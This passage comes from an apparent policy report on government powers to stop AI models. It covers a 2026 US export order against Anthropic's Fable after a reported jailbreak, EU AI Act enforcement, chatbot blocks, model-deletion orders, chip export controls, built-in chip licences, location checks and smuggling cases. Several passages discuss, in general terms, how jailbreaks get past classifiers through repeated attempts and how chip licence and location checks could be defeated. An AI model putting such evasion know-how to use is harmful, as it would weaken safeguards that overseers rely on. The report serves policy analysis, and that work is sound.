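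However, Anthropic also tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, gave some outside support. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what defenders would normally ask an AI system, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

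David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the government's case most forcefully. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cyber security. The executive order, signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

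The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was defending what Amazon had shown Fable doing, while officials were worried about what else the model might do, since Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. That concern also explains why the government did not act against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. R Street Institute, an American think tank, objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, but an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level of danger.

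Anthropic sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that works only on requests in that margin may leave the protection around dangerous requests intact. A universal jailbreak would unlock many kinds of hacking tasks, and Anthropic says that nobody has found one for Fable. If Amazon's technique worked only within the margin, as Anthropic maintains, it was weak evidence of a wider failure, but officials couldn't have been sure of that on Friday afternoon.

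*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary from Centre Law Group, defends stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days but a much weaker one for 18 days, because government testers could have tried the same prompts on older models over a weekend. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, didn't have to approve the letter. The government may have had better evidence than it has disclosed, but nobody outside government can check.

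### What the order achieved

Lutnick did not state a specific aim in his letter, so anyone judging whether the order succeeded has to rely on what officials said elsewhere. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the safety problem and put Fable back on general release, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Officials also wanted to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from hostile foreigners.

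The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier with the government, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few replies that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. It deals with only one technique, and the company expects people to find others.

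It is unclear whether Anthropic needed an order to do this. Sacks said it had refused to act. The company already had staff working on jailbreaks, so it might have made the same repair within weeks while Fable stayed online, or it might have decided the finding was too minor to need one. The order deserves more credit in the second case. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because the old safeguards were the reason for the order.

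The order stopped all use of the two models, but foreigners seeking help with hacking could still turn to substitutes. A hostile user could have got the demonstrated help from Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept online, or from Kimi K2.7, over which the US government had no comparable control. The order therefore protected people only against some further ability that a more successful attacker might have found in Fable. Nobody has published evidence that any attacker found one in the three days Fable was available, but the lack of a known attack does not prove that there was no danger, so it is impossible to judge whether the order prevented any harm.

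R Street Institute's objections would apply to any similar order. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and an American can forward a model's answers to a friend abroad. Anthropic avoided these problems and complied fully, but only by switching the models off for everyone, which went far beyond the order.

The order's total harm is hard to estimate. Anthropic had described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion claimed "existential" damage to its business. The organisations using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems lost access for at least two weeks, and foreign partners for longer, which may have left some computers more exposed. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. If foreign customers move to models that Washington can't switch off,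 the next such order will affect fewer people.

The order may also have changed how other developers behave. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners at the White House's request, but objected to making this the normal procedure. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution. A government might reasonably count this as a benefit if it leads to better testing. But OpenAI had already agreed to let the government test its models, so it might have cooperated without the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that restoring the models mostly returned the industry to its earlier position, apart from Anthropic's promise to cooperate more closely.

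### The European procedure

The European Union has set out its enforcement steps in advance. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Suppose a company now brought the Office a report like Amazon's about a model sold in Europe.

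The Office could begin with an informal conversation, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. Under Article 91 it could then demand the developer's test results and other documents. In its request, it has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fine for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the Office, can also raise a formal alert about a model under Article 90.

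If the documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely across the Union. For Fable, the evaluators could have run Amazon's prompts on several models and compared the results.

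The strongest measures are in Article 93, which lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the Act's definitions, which cover AI systems, withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall also takes existing copies out of service or disables them. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, but doesn't expressly require one before a withdrawal. In an emergency the Commission could therefore argue that it may order a withdrawal first and evaluate afterwards, much as Lutnick did. It would still have to show that the measure was necessary and appropriate, and the developer has procedural rights under Article 94, including a chance to be heard.

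A developer that refuses faces a fine under Article 101, up to the limits described earlier, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase. The Commission cannot shut a model down itself, so a company willing to pay the fine could keep the model running while it fought the case. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, which weakens any case against an older model.

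The Commission's only publicly known use of these powers is the round of questions it sent to developers in late August, so it is too early to tell whether the procedure works. The procedure is fairer than a letter sent at 5:21 on a Friday, and it would leave a better record of what the regulator was trying to achieve. But it might be too slow to deal with a dangerous jailbreak that criminals were already sharing.

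Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody had stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal authority for economic and informational harms, and technical means for physical harms and for AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. Better laws would therefore help more with a misleading chatbot than with an agent that has spread across several companies' servers. The figures depend on which incidents people reported and how the language models classified them, so they are only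 a rough guide.

### National blocks of chatbots

A country can try to stop its residents from using a foreign model that it can't change. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a data leak and the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for collecting training data. In response, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. It reopened the service on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

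To measure the effects of the block, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Web searches and data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, indicated that Italians increased their use of tools to get round the block. These figures are aggregates, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users regained access that way, and some programmers may have returned to their old methods. But the figures suggest that the block disrupted people's work for days, although the order stood for four weeks.

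The order still achieved part of its aim, which was to change how OpenAI treated personal data. The block put effective pressure on OpenAI because the company wanted to do business in Italy, and it didn't have to keep every Italian off the service to do so. It was less successful at protecting children, since a thirteen-year-old can lie about her age.

Italy had less leverage over the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 the same authority asked what personal data the company collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own cloud services. An Italian company could use the model without sending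 anything to China. That may have been enough for the authority, whose concern was where the data went, but the order would have left most of the danger in place if the danger had been the model itself.

Three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, over harm to people who weren't using it. Around the new year of 2026, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines later that week. X restricted the feature, and all three countries had restored access by early February, Indonesia on condition that the company kept its promises.

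The blocks appear to have succeeded, but X might have restricted the feature without them because other governments were acting at the same time. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one two days later. No known study like the Italian one has measured how many Indonesians or Malaysians kept using Grok through a VPN. Even a perfect block would have given only partial protection, because someone in another country could still have made a degrading image of a Malaysian woman and sent it to her colleagues. For this harm, the change to the product mattered much more than the number of people the block kept out.

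### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models. The clearest example is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. The FTC required Everalbum to delete the pictures, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made from them, and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. The company had 90 days to swear under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed the models.

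The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had gathered and the models built from them, and tell outside companies holding them to do the same. Lawyers call such deletion orders algorithmic disgorgement, because they take away what a company gained by breaking the law. Private plaintiffs ask for them too. The New York Times wants the court in its copyright suit against OpenAI to order the destruction of models trained on its articles.

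A sworn statement is reasonable proof for this purpose. If a forgotten copy had survived on an old laptop, Everalbum would have gained nothing unless it used the copy, and using it would have risked exposure. A regulator that wants a dangerous model deleted needs much stronger proof, because one surviving copy may be enough to cause harm. Suppose a developer has 50 copies of a model on servers, backup drives and employees' machines, and investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 50 is less than 8 per cent.

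Investigators can search for exact copies of a model by computing a fingerprint, a short code derived from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the search misses altered copies. Developers routinely compress models by storing each weight less precisely, which alters nearly the whole file but preserves most of the model's abilities. The search might also miss a version retrained for a particular customer.

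Distillation creates a harder problem, because the new model may contain none of the original weights. Investigators can compare how two models answer unusual questions, and a close match would be evidence that one descended from the other. But they can only test the models they know about. Records of file transfers and training runs can narrow the search, if the developer kept them and nobody tampered with them. Even then, an inspector could report how thoroughly she had searched and that she had found no remaining copies, but she couldn't honestly certify that none existed.

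Deletion can also destroy evidence. If an AI system has caused an accident, investigators may need its weights to find out why, and the developer may need them to test a fix. A regulator would usually do better to have the company give one copy to an independent custodian and delete the rest. That copy would need strict protection, since its theft would defeat the order's purpose.

### When the weights are already public

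All these orders depend on someone being able to carry them out. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall those that people had already saved, and a court order to Meta wouldn't have changed that.

A government can still order large websites to stop distributing a model. This makes the model harder to find and may deter casual users, which helps if the danger comes from people with little skill or patience. The order does little to stop a criminal group that already has the file.

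The European rules also become harder to apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safety training takes far less, so the person who does it would usually fall outside Article 93. The original developer could obey a withdrawal order in full while the altered copies kept running. Other laws might apply to the person who altered the model, but a regulator would have to find that person first.

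Once a model has been published, an authority has to deal separately with every host and user, and many will be in countries where its orders have no force. Anyone running the model still needs chips. The largest models require expensive equipment, which users must either own or rent from a company, and a government may have some power over that company.

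## Cutting off and seizing computing power

A government can interfere with access to computing power at several points, from chip manufacturing to the electricity supply. Most of the measures it can use today against a foreign developer work too slowly to stop a training run that has already begun.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. The grades are based on published research, not new tests, and the paper uses the more cautious grade where researchers disagreed. The last column of the table follows those grades except for electricity, because the paper covers monitoring a site's power but not disconnecting it.

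| Cutoff point | Who acts | How fast it bites | What else it shuts down | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan | Years | Production of ordinary chips | Yes |
| Chip exports | Mainly the United States | Months to years | Harmless projects that need the same chips | Yes |
| Cloud account | The cloud company, sometimes on a state's orders | Minutes | The customer's other work | Yes |
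| Licence built into the chip | Whoever can sign licences | When the current licence runs out | Everything on that chip | No, it needs research |
| Electricity | The grid operator or utility, on a state's orders | Seconds, or days if the site has generators | Every customer in the building | Technically yes; legal powers vary |

### Stock and flow

An export ban stops new deliveries of chips but doesn't remove those already in use. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and buys another 500,000 a year. Two years after a complete ban, it still has about a million, whereas without the ban it would have had two million. The ban has halved the country's computing power relative to that baseline, but no developer has lost any chips. A company that was training a model on 100,000 chips when the ban began can finish the run.

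A cloud or power cutoff, by contrast, stops work on the affected chips at once but leaves the country with as many chips as before. A government that wants to slow a rival's whole industry over several years therefore has reason to ban exports, while one that fears a particular training run has to stop the chips running it.

Smuggling affects the two aims differently. If smugglers bring in 100,000 chips a year, the country in the example has 1.2 million after two years, so the ban has prevented 80 per cent of the growth. But 100,000 smuggled chips in one building are enough for a very large training run.

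### Chip exports and chip-making equipment

A ban on new chip-making machines takes the longest to have an effect, because factories can keep using the machines they already have. But those machines need regular maintenance, so a government can also reduce existing factories' output by keeping the manufacturer's engineers away. The Match Act, one of three chip bills before the US Congress in late 2026, would use this need for maintenance against China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that earlier wording would have barred companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing certain machines there. The latest version would let them do so with American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so a full cutoff would be expensive for an ally's most important technology company.

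Manufacturers also break the existing rules. In February 2026 the US government announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). A fine of twice the equipment's value should deter other companies, but it doesn't recover the equipment.

The United States has weakened its own ban on selling chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for 25 per cent of the sales, as Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported. A month later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption that officials would refuse export licences for such chips with case-by-case review. The rule caps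 a product's shipments to China at half of what the company sells for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China anyway. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would block sales of the next generation of chips for at least 18 months, which would make the policy harder for a president to reverse.

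### Cloud accounts

Cloud companies routinely suspend customers for fraud or unpaid bills, and they can use the same controls to enforce a government's decision, even against a customer in another country. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

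The method fails against a developer that owns its chips. Other developers can move to a provider in a less strict country or divide the work among several. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, the American research institute, that BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, could have been trained in 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each, so that each provider would have seen only a modest job. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy in tests with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

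The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies regulates cloud access by requiring licences for the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for the American chips it uses to give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out the largest runs. But they could complete a run of 10^24, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in about 39 days. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't lawfully avoid it by renting 700 chips at each of ten cooperating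 sites.

This approach also avoids the legal question in the Anthropic case, whether a foreigner who uses a model remotely has received an export. The new rule regulates what the owner does with the hardware, so it covers chips that data centres installed before the rule existed. Enforcing it abroad is harder. The Vanguard USA reports that operators who already serve Chinese companies face restrictions on future exports if they miss the 90-day deadline for a licence. That threat will persuade a company that needs more Nvidia chips, but it will have much less effect on one that already has enough.

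Ownership is another weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The November rule requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports. Those reports must name the buyer's ultimate parent, which will help only if the buyer reports it truthfully and someone checks.

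### Electricity

Cutting the power stops a cluster regardless of who made the chips or whether its owner rents or buys them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws more than 125 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is too much to replace quickly from another source. But most large data centres have batteries and diesel generators that can run them for a day or more, and some have their own gas turbines, so officials would also have to cut off the fuel supply. Even in a sudden blackout, the developer loses little work because it regularly saves the partly trained weights.

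Governments can already cut power to large electricity users for other reasons. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users, including data centres, to be able to reduce their load when the grid is short of power. Officials would need separate legal authority to act against a dangerous training run, because it isn't a grid emergency. Cutting a data centre's power would also interrupt service to every other customer that relies on it, possibly including a hospital.

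China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent. In June 2021, authorities in Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mines, and other provinces took similar steps. Bitcoin's worldwide computing power fell by about half within weeks, but recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share fell to almost nothing that summer and was back to about a fifth by September, apparently because miners were operating in secret. AI training would be harder to move because it needs larger sites and fast connections between chips.

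### Licences built into chips

A chip could have a built-in cutoff that works wherever the chip is. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which each chip has a limited allowance of computation and needs a licence to get more. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority returns a licence that contains this number and a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits at the factory. Because the random number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip introduces errors into its calculations, which makes it useless.

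Thousands of small security blocks across the chip would each make this check, so disabling one wouldn't defeat the system. The 10,000 blocks in Petrie's design would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. A variant from RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel has similarly sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays.

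No AI chip has such a system yet. The H100 can prove to a remote computer which software it is running, but Nvidia designed that feature for companies sharing a cloud, and it doesn't protect the chip from someone who can physically open it. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and that it would take four more years for enough new chips to come into use. Older chips would stay outside the system, and smugglers would presumably pay more for them.

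A well-equipped criminal group could try to disrupt the licence check by briefly changing the chip's voltage. A state laboratory could cut into the circuits with an ion beam, though doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari therefore suggests hardware that shows evidence of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections. This standard makes sense for a treaty with inspectors, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips, which no inspector will see.

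### Location checks and the bills in Congress

A simpler measure would only establish where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the answer within two milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear closer than it is unless someone extracts its secret key and answers from a machine in Singapore. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

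The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require some check of this kind on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips.

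Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of its chips for government audits. By then, all three bills were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's unnamed sources said that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed agreed to keep them in the final version. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

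None of these checks would switch a chip off. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, manufacturers would have to track chips and notify the government of suspected diversion. Once the government knew that a chip was in the wrong country, it would still have to find a way to act.

### Objections to remote disablement

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw and a gift to hackers. This is a serious objection to chips that shut down on command, since someone who stole the key could disable hospitals, banks and laboratories at once. The objection is weaker against Petrie's licences, because someone who stole the signing key could issue false licences and free every chip from control, which would defeat the system but wouldn't turn anything off.

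But a hacker could also attack the licensing authority, and chips everywhere would stop as their allowances ran out. Longer allowances would protect against this but would also slow enforcement. With a 30-day allowance, a developer that had just renewed could finish a 29-day training run after the authority had decided to stop it. Probably no allowance is both long enough to protect ordinary users and short enough for an emergency.

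Buyers might also lose trust in the chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Foreign customers who expect Washington to be able to switch off their hardware have a reason to buy from someone else, and American control over chips depends on their having few alternatives. Supporters reply that manufacturers could publish the design of the security circuits for outsiders to examine. That would reassure some buyers who worry about hackers, but not a government that thinks the United States might switch off its chips.

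Ansari regards abuse by the controlling state as the main obstacle and doubts that better engineering can remove it. The IAEA inspects reactors with the consent of their governments and has no means of turning them off. The usual reply is to share control among several governments, but the result depends on what they have to agree about. If all must agree before a chip is disabled, one government friendly to a dangerous developer can protect it. If all must agree to renew a licence, any one of them can shut the chip down by refusing. Majority rule would avoid both problems, though the United States would have to accept that other countries could outvote it on American-designed hardware.

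The objections make general remote disablement a bad idea for now. They are much weaker against location checks, which can't stop anyone's work.

### How much time a seizure buys

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second

A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the authorities seize half the chips before the run starts, the other half can complete it in about 58 days.

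| Share of chips seized | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | None |
| 50 per cent | 58 days | 29 days |
| 75 per cent | 116 days | 87 days |
| 90 per cent | 289 days | 260 days |
| 99 per cent | Nearly 8 years | Nearly 8 years |

Most of the benefit comes from the last chips seized. Taking half the cluster causes a delay of one month, while taking nine-tenths causes a delay of more than eight months. The last row also shows the effect of RAND's proposal to slow unlicensed chips to 1 per cent of their speed.

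These figures assume that the seizure comes before the run and that the developer can't replace anything. If the authorities take half the chips on day 20, nine days' work remains, and the delay is nine days. If they take half at the start and the developer finds replacements ten days later, the delay is five days, because the remaining chips kept working. The developer might also send its half-trained weights to a partner that has its own cluster. Seizing half the chips therefore delays the run by at most a month, unless the authorities also stop the other half and the developer can't buy or rent more.

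### The legal routes to a seizure

Customs officers can detain a shipment of chips if they suspect that the exporter has no licence or has misdescribed the goods. To keep the chips, the government needs forfeiture, which makes it their legal owner. Prosecutors can seek forfeiture as part of a criminal sentence or bring a civil case against the goods, which doesn't require a conviction. These powers work well at an American port but are nearly useless once the chips are running in Shenzhen, because no official there will carry out an American court's order.

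Police usually need a warrant to seize a server in their own country. In the United States, they must show probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime or was used to commit one. Because the warrant is for an investigation, the police may copy the data and leave the server running. Seizures can also harm bystanders. After US authorities shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload in 2012, its hosting company was left with more than a thousand idle servers, and ordinary customers couldn't retrieve their files. A raid on a shared AI data centre could affect far more people.

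Both routes depend on someone having broken the law. A developer that trains a dangerous model on legally bought chips may have committed no offence, in which case a government would need a new statute or an emergency power to seize the chips.

The MIRI draft treaty would create such an offence among its members. Members would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, and Article XII would let them seize clusters from a violator. The host government's own police could collect the chips if it cooperated, but otherwise seizing them would take soldiers, and the legal limits on force would apply. Chips still work after a seizure, unlike after a bombing, so a state racing to build powerful AI could take a rival's cluster and use it. The treaty would therefore need to require that seized chips be sent to a monitored site or destroyed.

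### The smuggling cases

American prosecutors have had some success in stopping chips bound for China. In December 2025 they announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* alleges that workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that didn't exist. The paperwork described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

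Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors announced the case on the same day that Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, and many of the smuggled chips were H200s. Trump's announcement makes it hard to say what harm the seizure prevented, though it doesn't excuse the smuggling.

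The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw, and two others. The three allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million of them on to China (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* says the diverted chips were worth billions, but that figure may include everything the firm bought. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts and will be sentenced in September 2027. The third man, Steven Chang, is still at large.

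The Super Micro indictment also shows how an inspection can fail. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors had been looking at dummy machines and that the real ones were already in China. A recording from that December allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a visit by Commerce Department officials. A signal from the chips would have been much harder to fake.

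In October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, a Californian dealer accused of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one purchase of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list named Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice soon told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. In a smaller case in Tampa, a supposed estate agency sent 400 older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and authorities intercepted 50 H200s. In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and allege that 74 of them entered China.

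Dennis puts the total for the four American cases at about $974 million, which is only a rough guide because it mixes completed sales, attempts and bank transfers. Servers of the kind Lui bought normally hold eight chips, so his purchase works out to about $35,000 a chip. At that price, $974 million would buy about 28,000 chips, and the $50 million from Gatekeeper would buy at most 1,400.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that middle figure is right, the cases, which cover several years, account for at most a fifth of a single year's smuggling, and the Gatekeeper seizure recovered about 1 per cent. If the true figure is near the bottom of the range, prosecutors have found a large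 part of it. Ansari quotes the governance researcher Haydn Belfield as saying that most assessments regard the diversion as relatively small. It may well be small compared with the computing power of American companies, but 140,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster could complete the run in the illustration in three weeks.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributed this to using less compute in training. A company gains little by admitting such a weakness, so the admission is fairly credible. Belfield judges the controls mostly successful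 at limiting the spread of the most advanced chips.

On the other side, Chinese companies have built strong models despite the restrictions. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, on 2,048 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first American rules. Ansari also cites research by Cheung, who found that Chinese-made chips were approaching the performance of recent Western designs and that Chinese models were matching leading American ones within months. Shrivastava, however, considers Chinese chipmaking generations behind in important areas. Both could be right, because a country may be able to design good chips but not manufacture enough of them.

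Some critics go further and argue that the controls have backfired. Ansari discusses a mathematical model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict rules can speed up a rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow constant evasion. The model shows how the controls could backfire, but doesn't establish that they have. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before October 2022, so its later progress can't all be a response to the controls.

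The dispute is about how far Chinese developers would have trailed American ones without the controls. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023. The controls added five months to that gap if it would otherwise have been two, and nothing if it would have been seven anyway. The size of the gap alone doesn't show how much the controls added, because Chinese developers also learn from published research and can train on the answers of American models. No one has observed a complete cutoff either, since Chinese companies could buy weakened chips, rent better ones abroad or turn to smugglers throughout the period.

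On balance, the controls have probably limited how many large training runs Chinese companies can attempt and how many customers they can serve, without preventing them from building models close to the best. That is an achievement if the aim is to restrain a rival's industry, but it would do little to reassure a government that feared one particular model, because the developer would need only enough chips for one successful run.

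## Sabotage and military strikes on data centres

A government that fears a particular training run, and can't stop it by withholding chips, might try to damage the run or the building that houses it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage alone could deter a state from attempting a dangerous project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. No government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI project, so the evidence comes from other attacks, mainly a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and the drones that hit cloud data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

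### The argument for mutual sabotage

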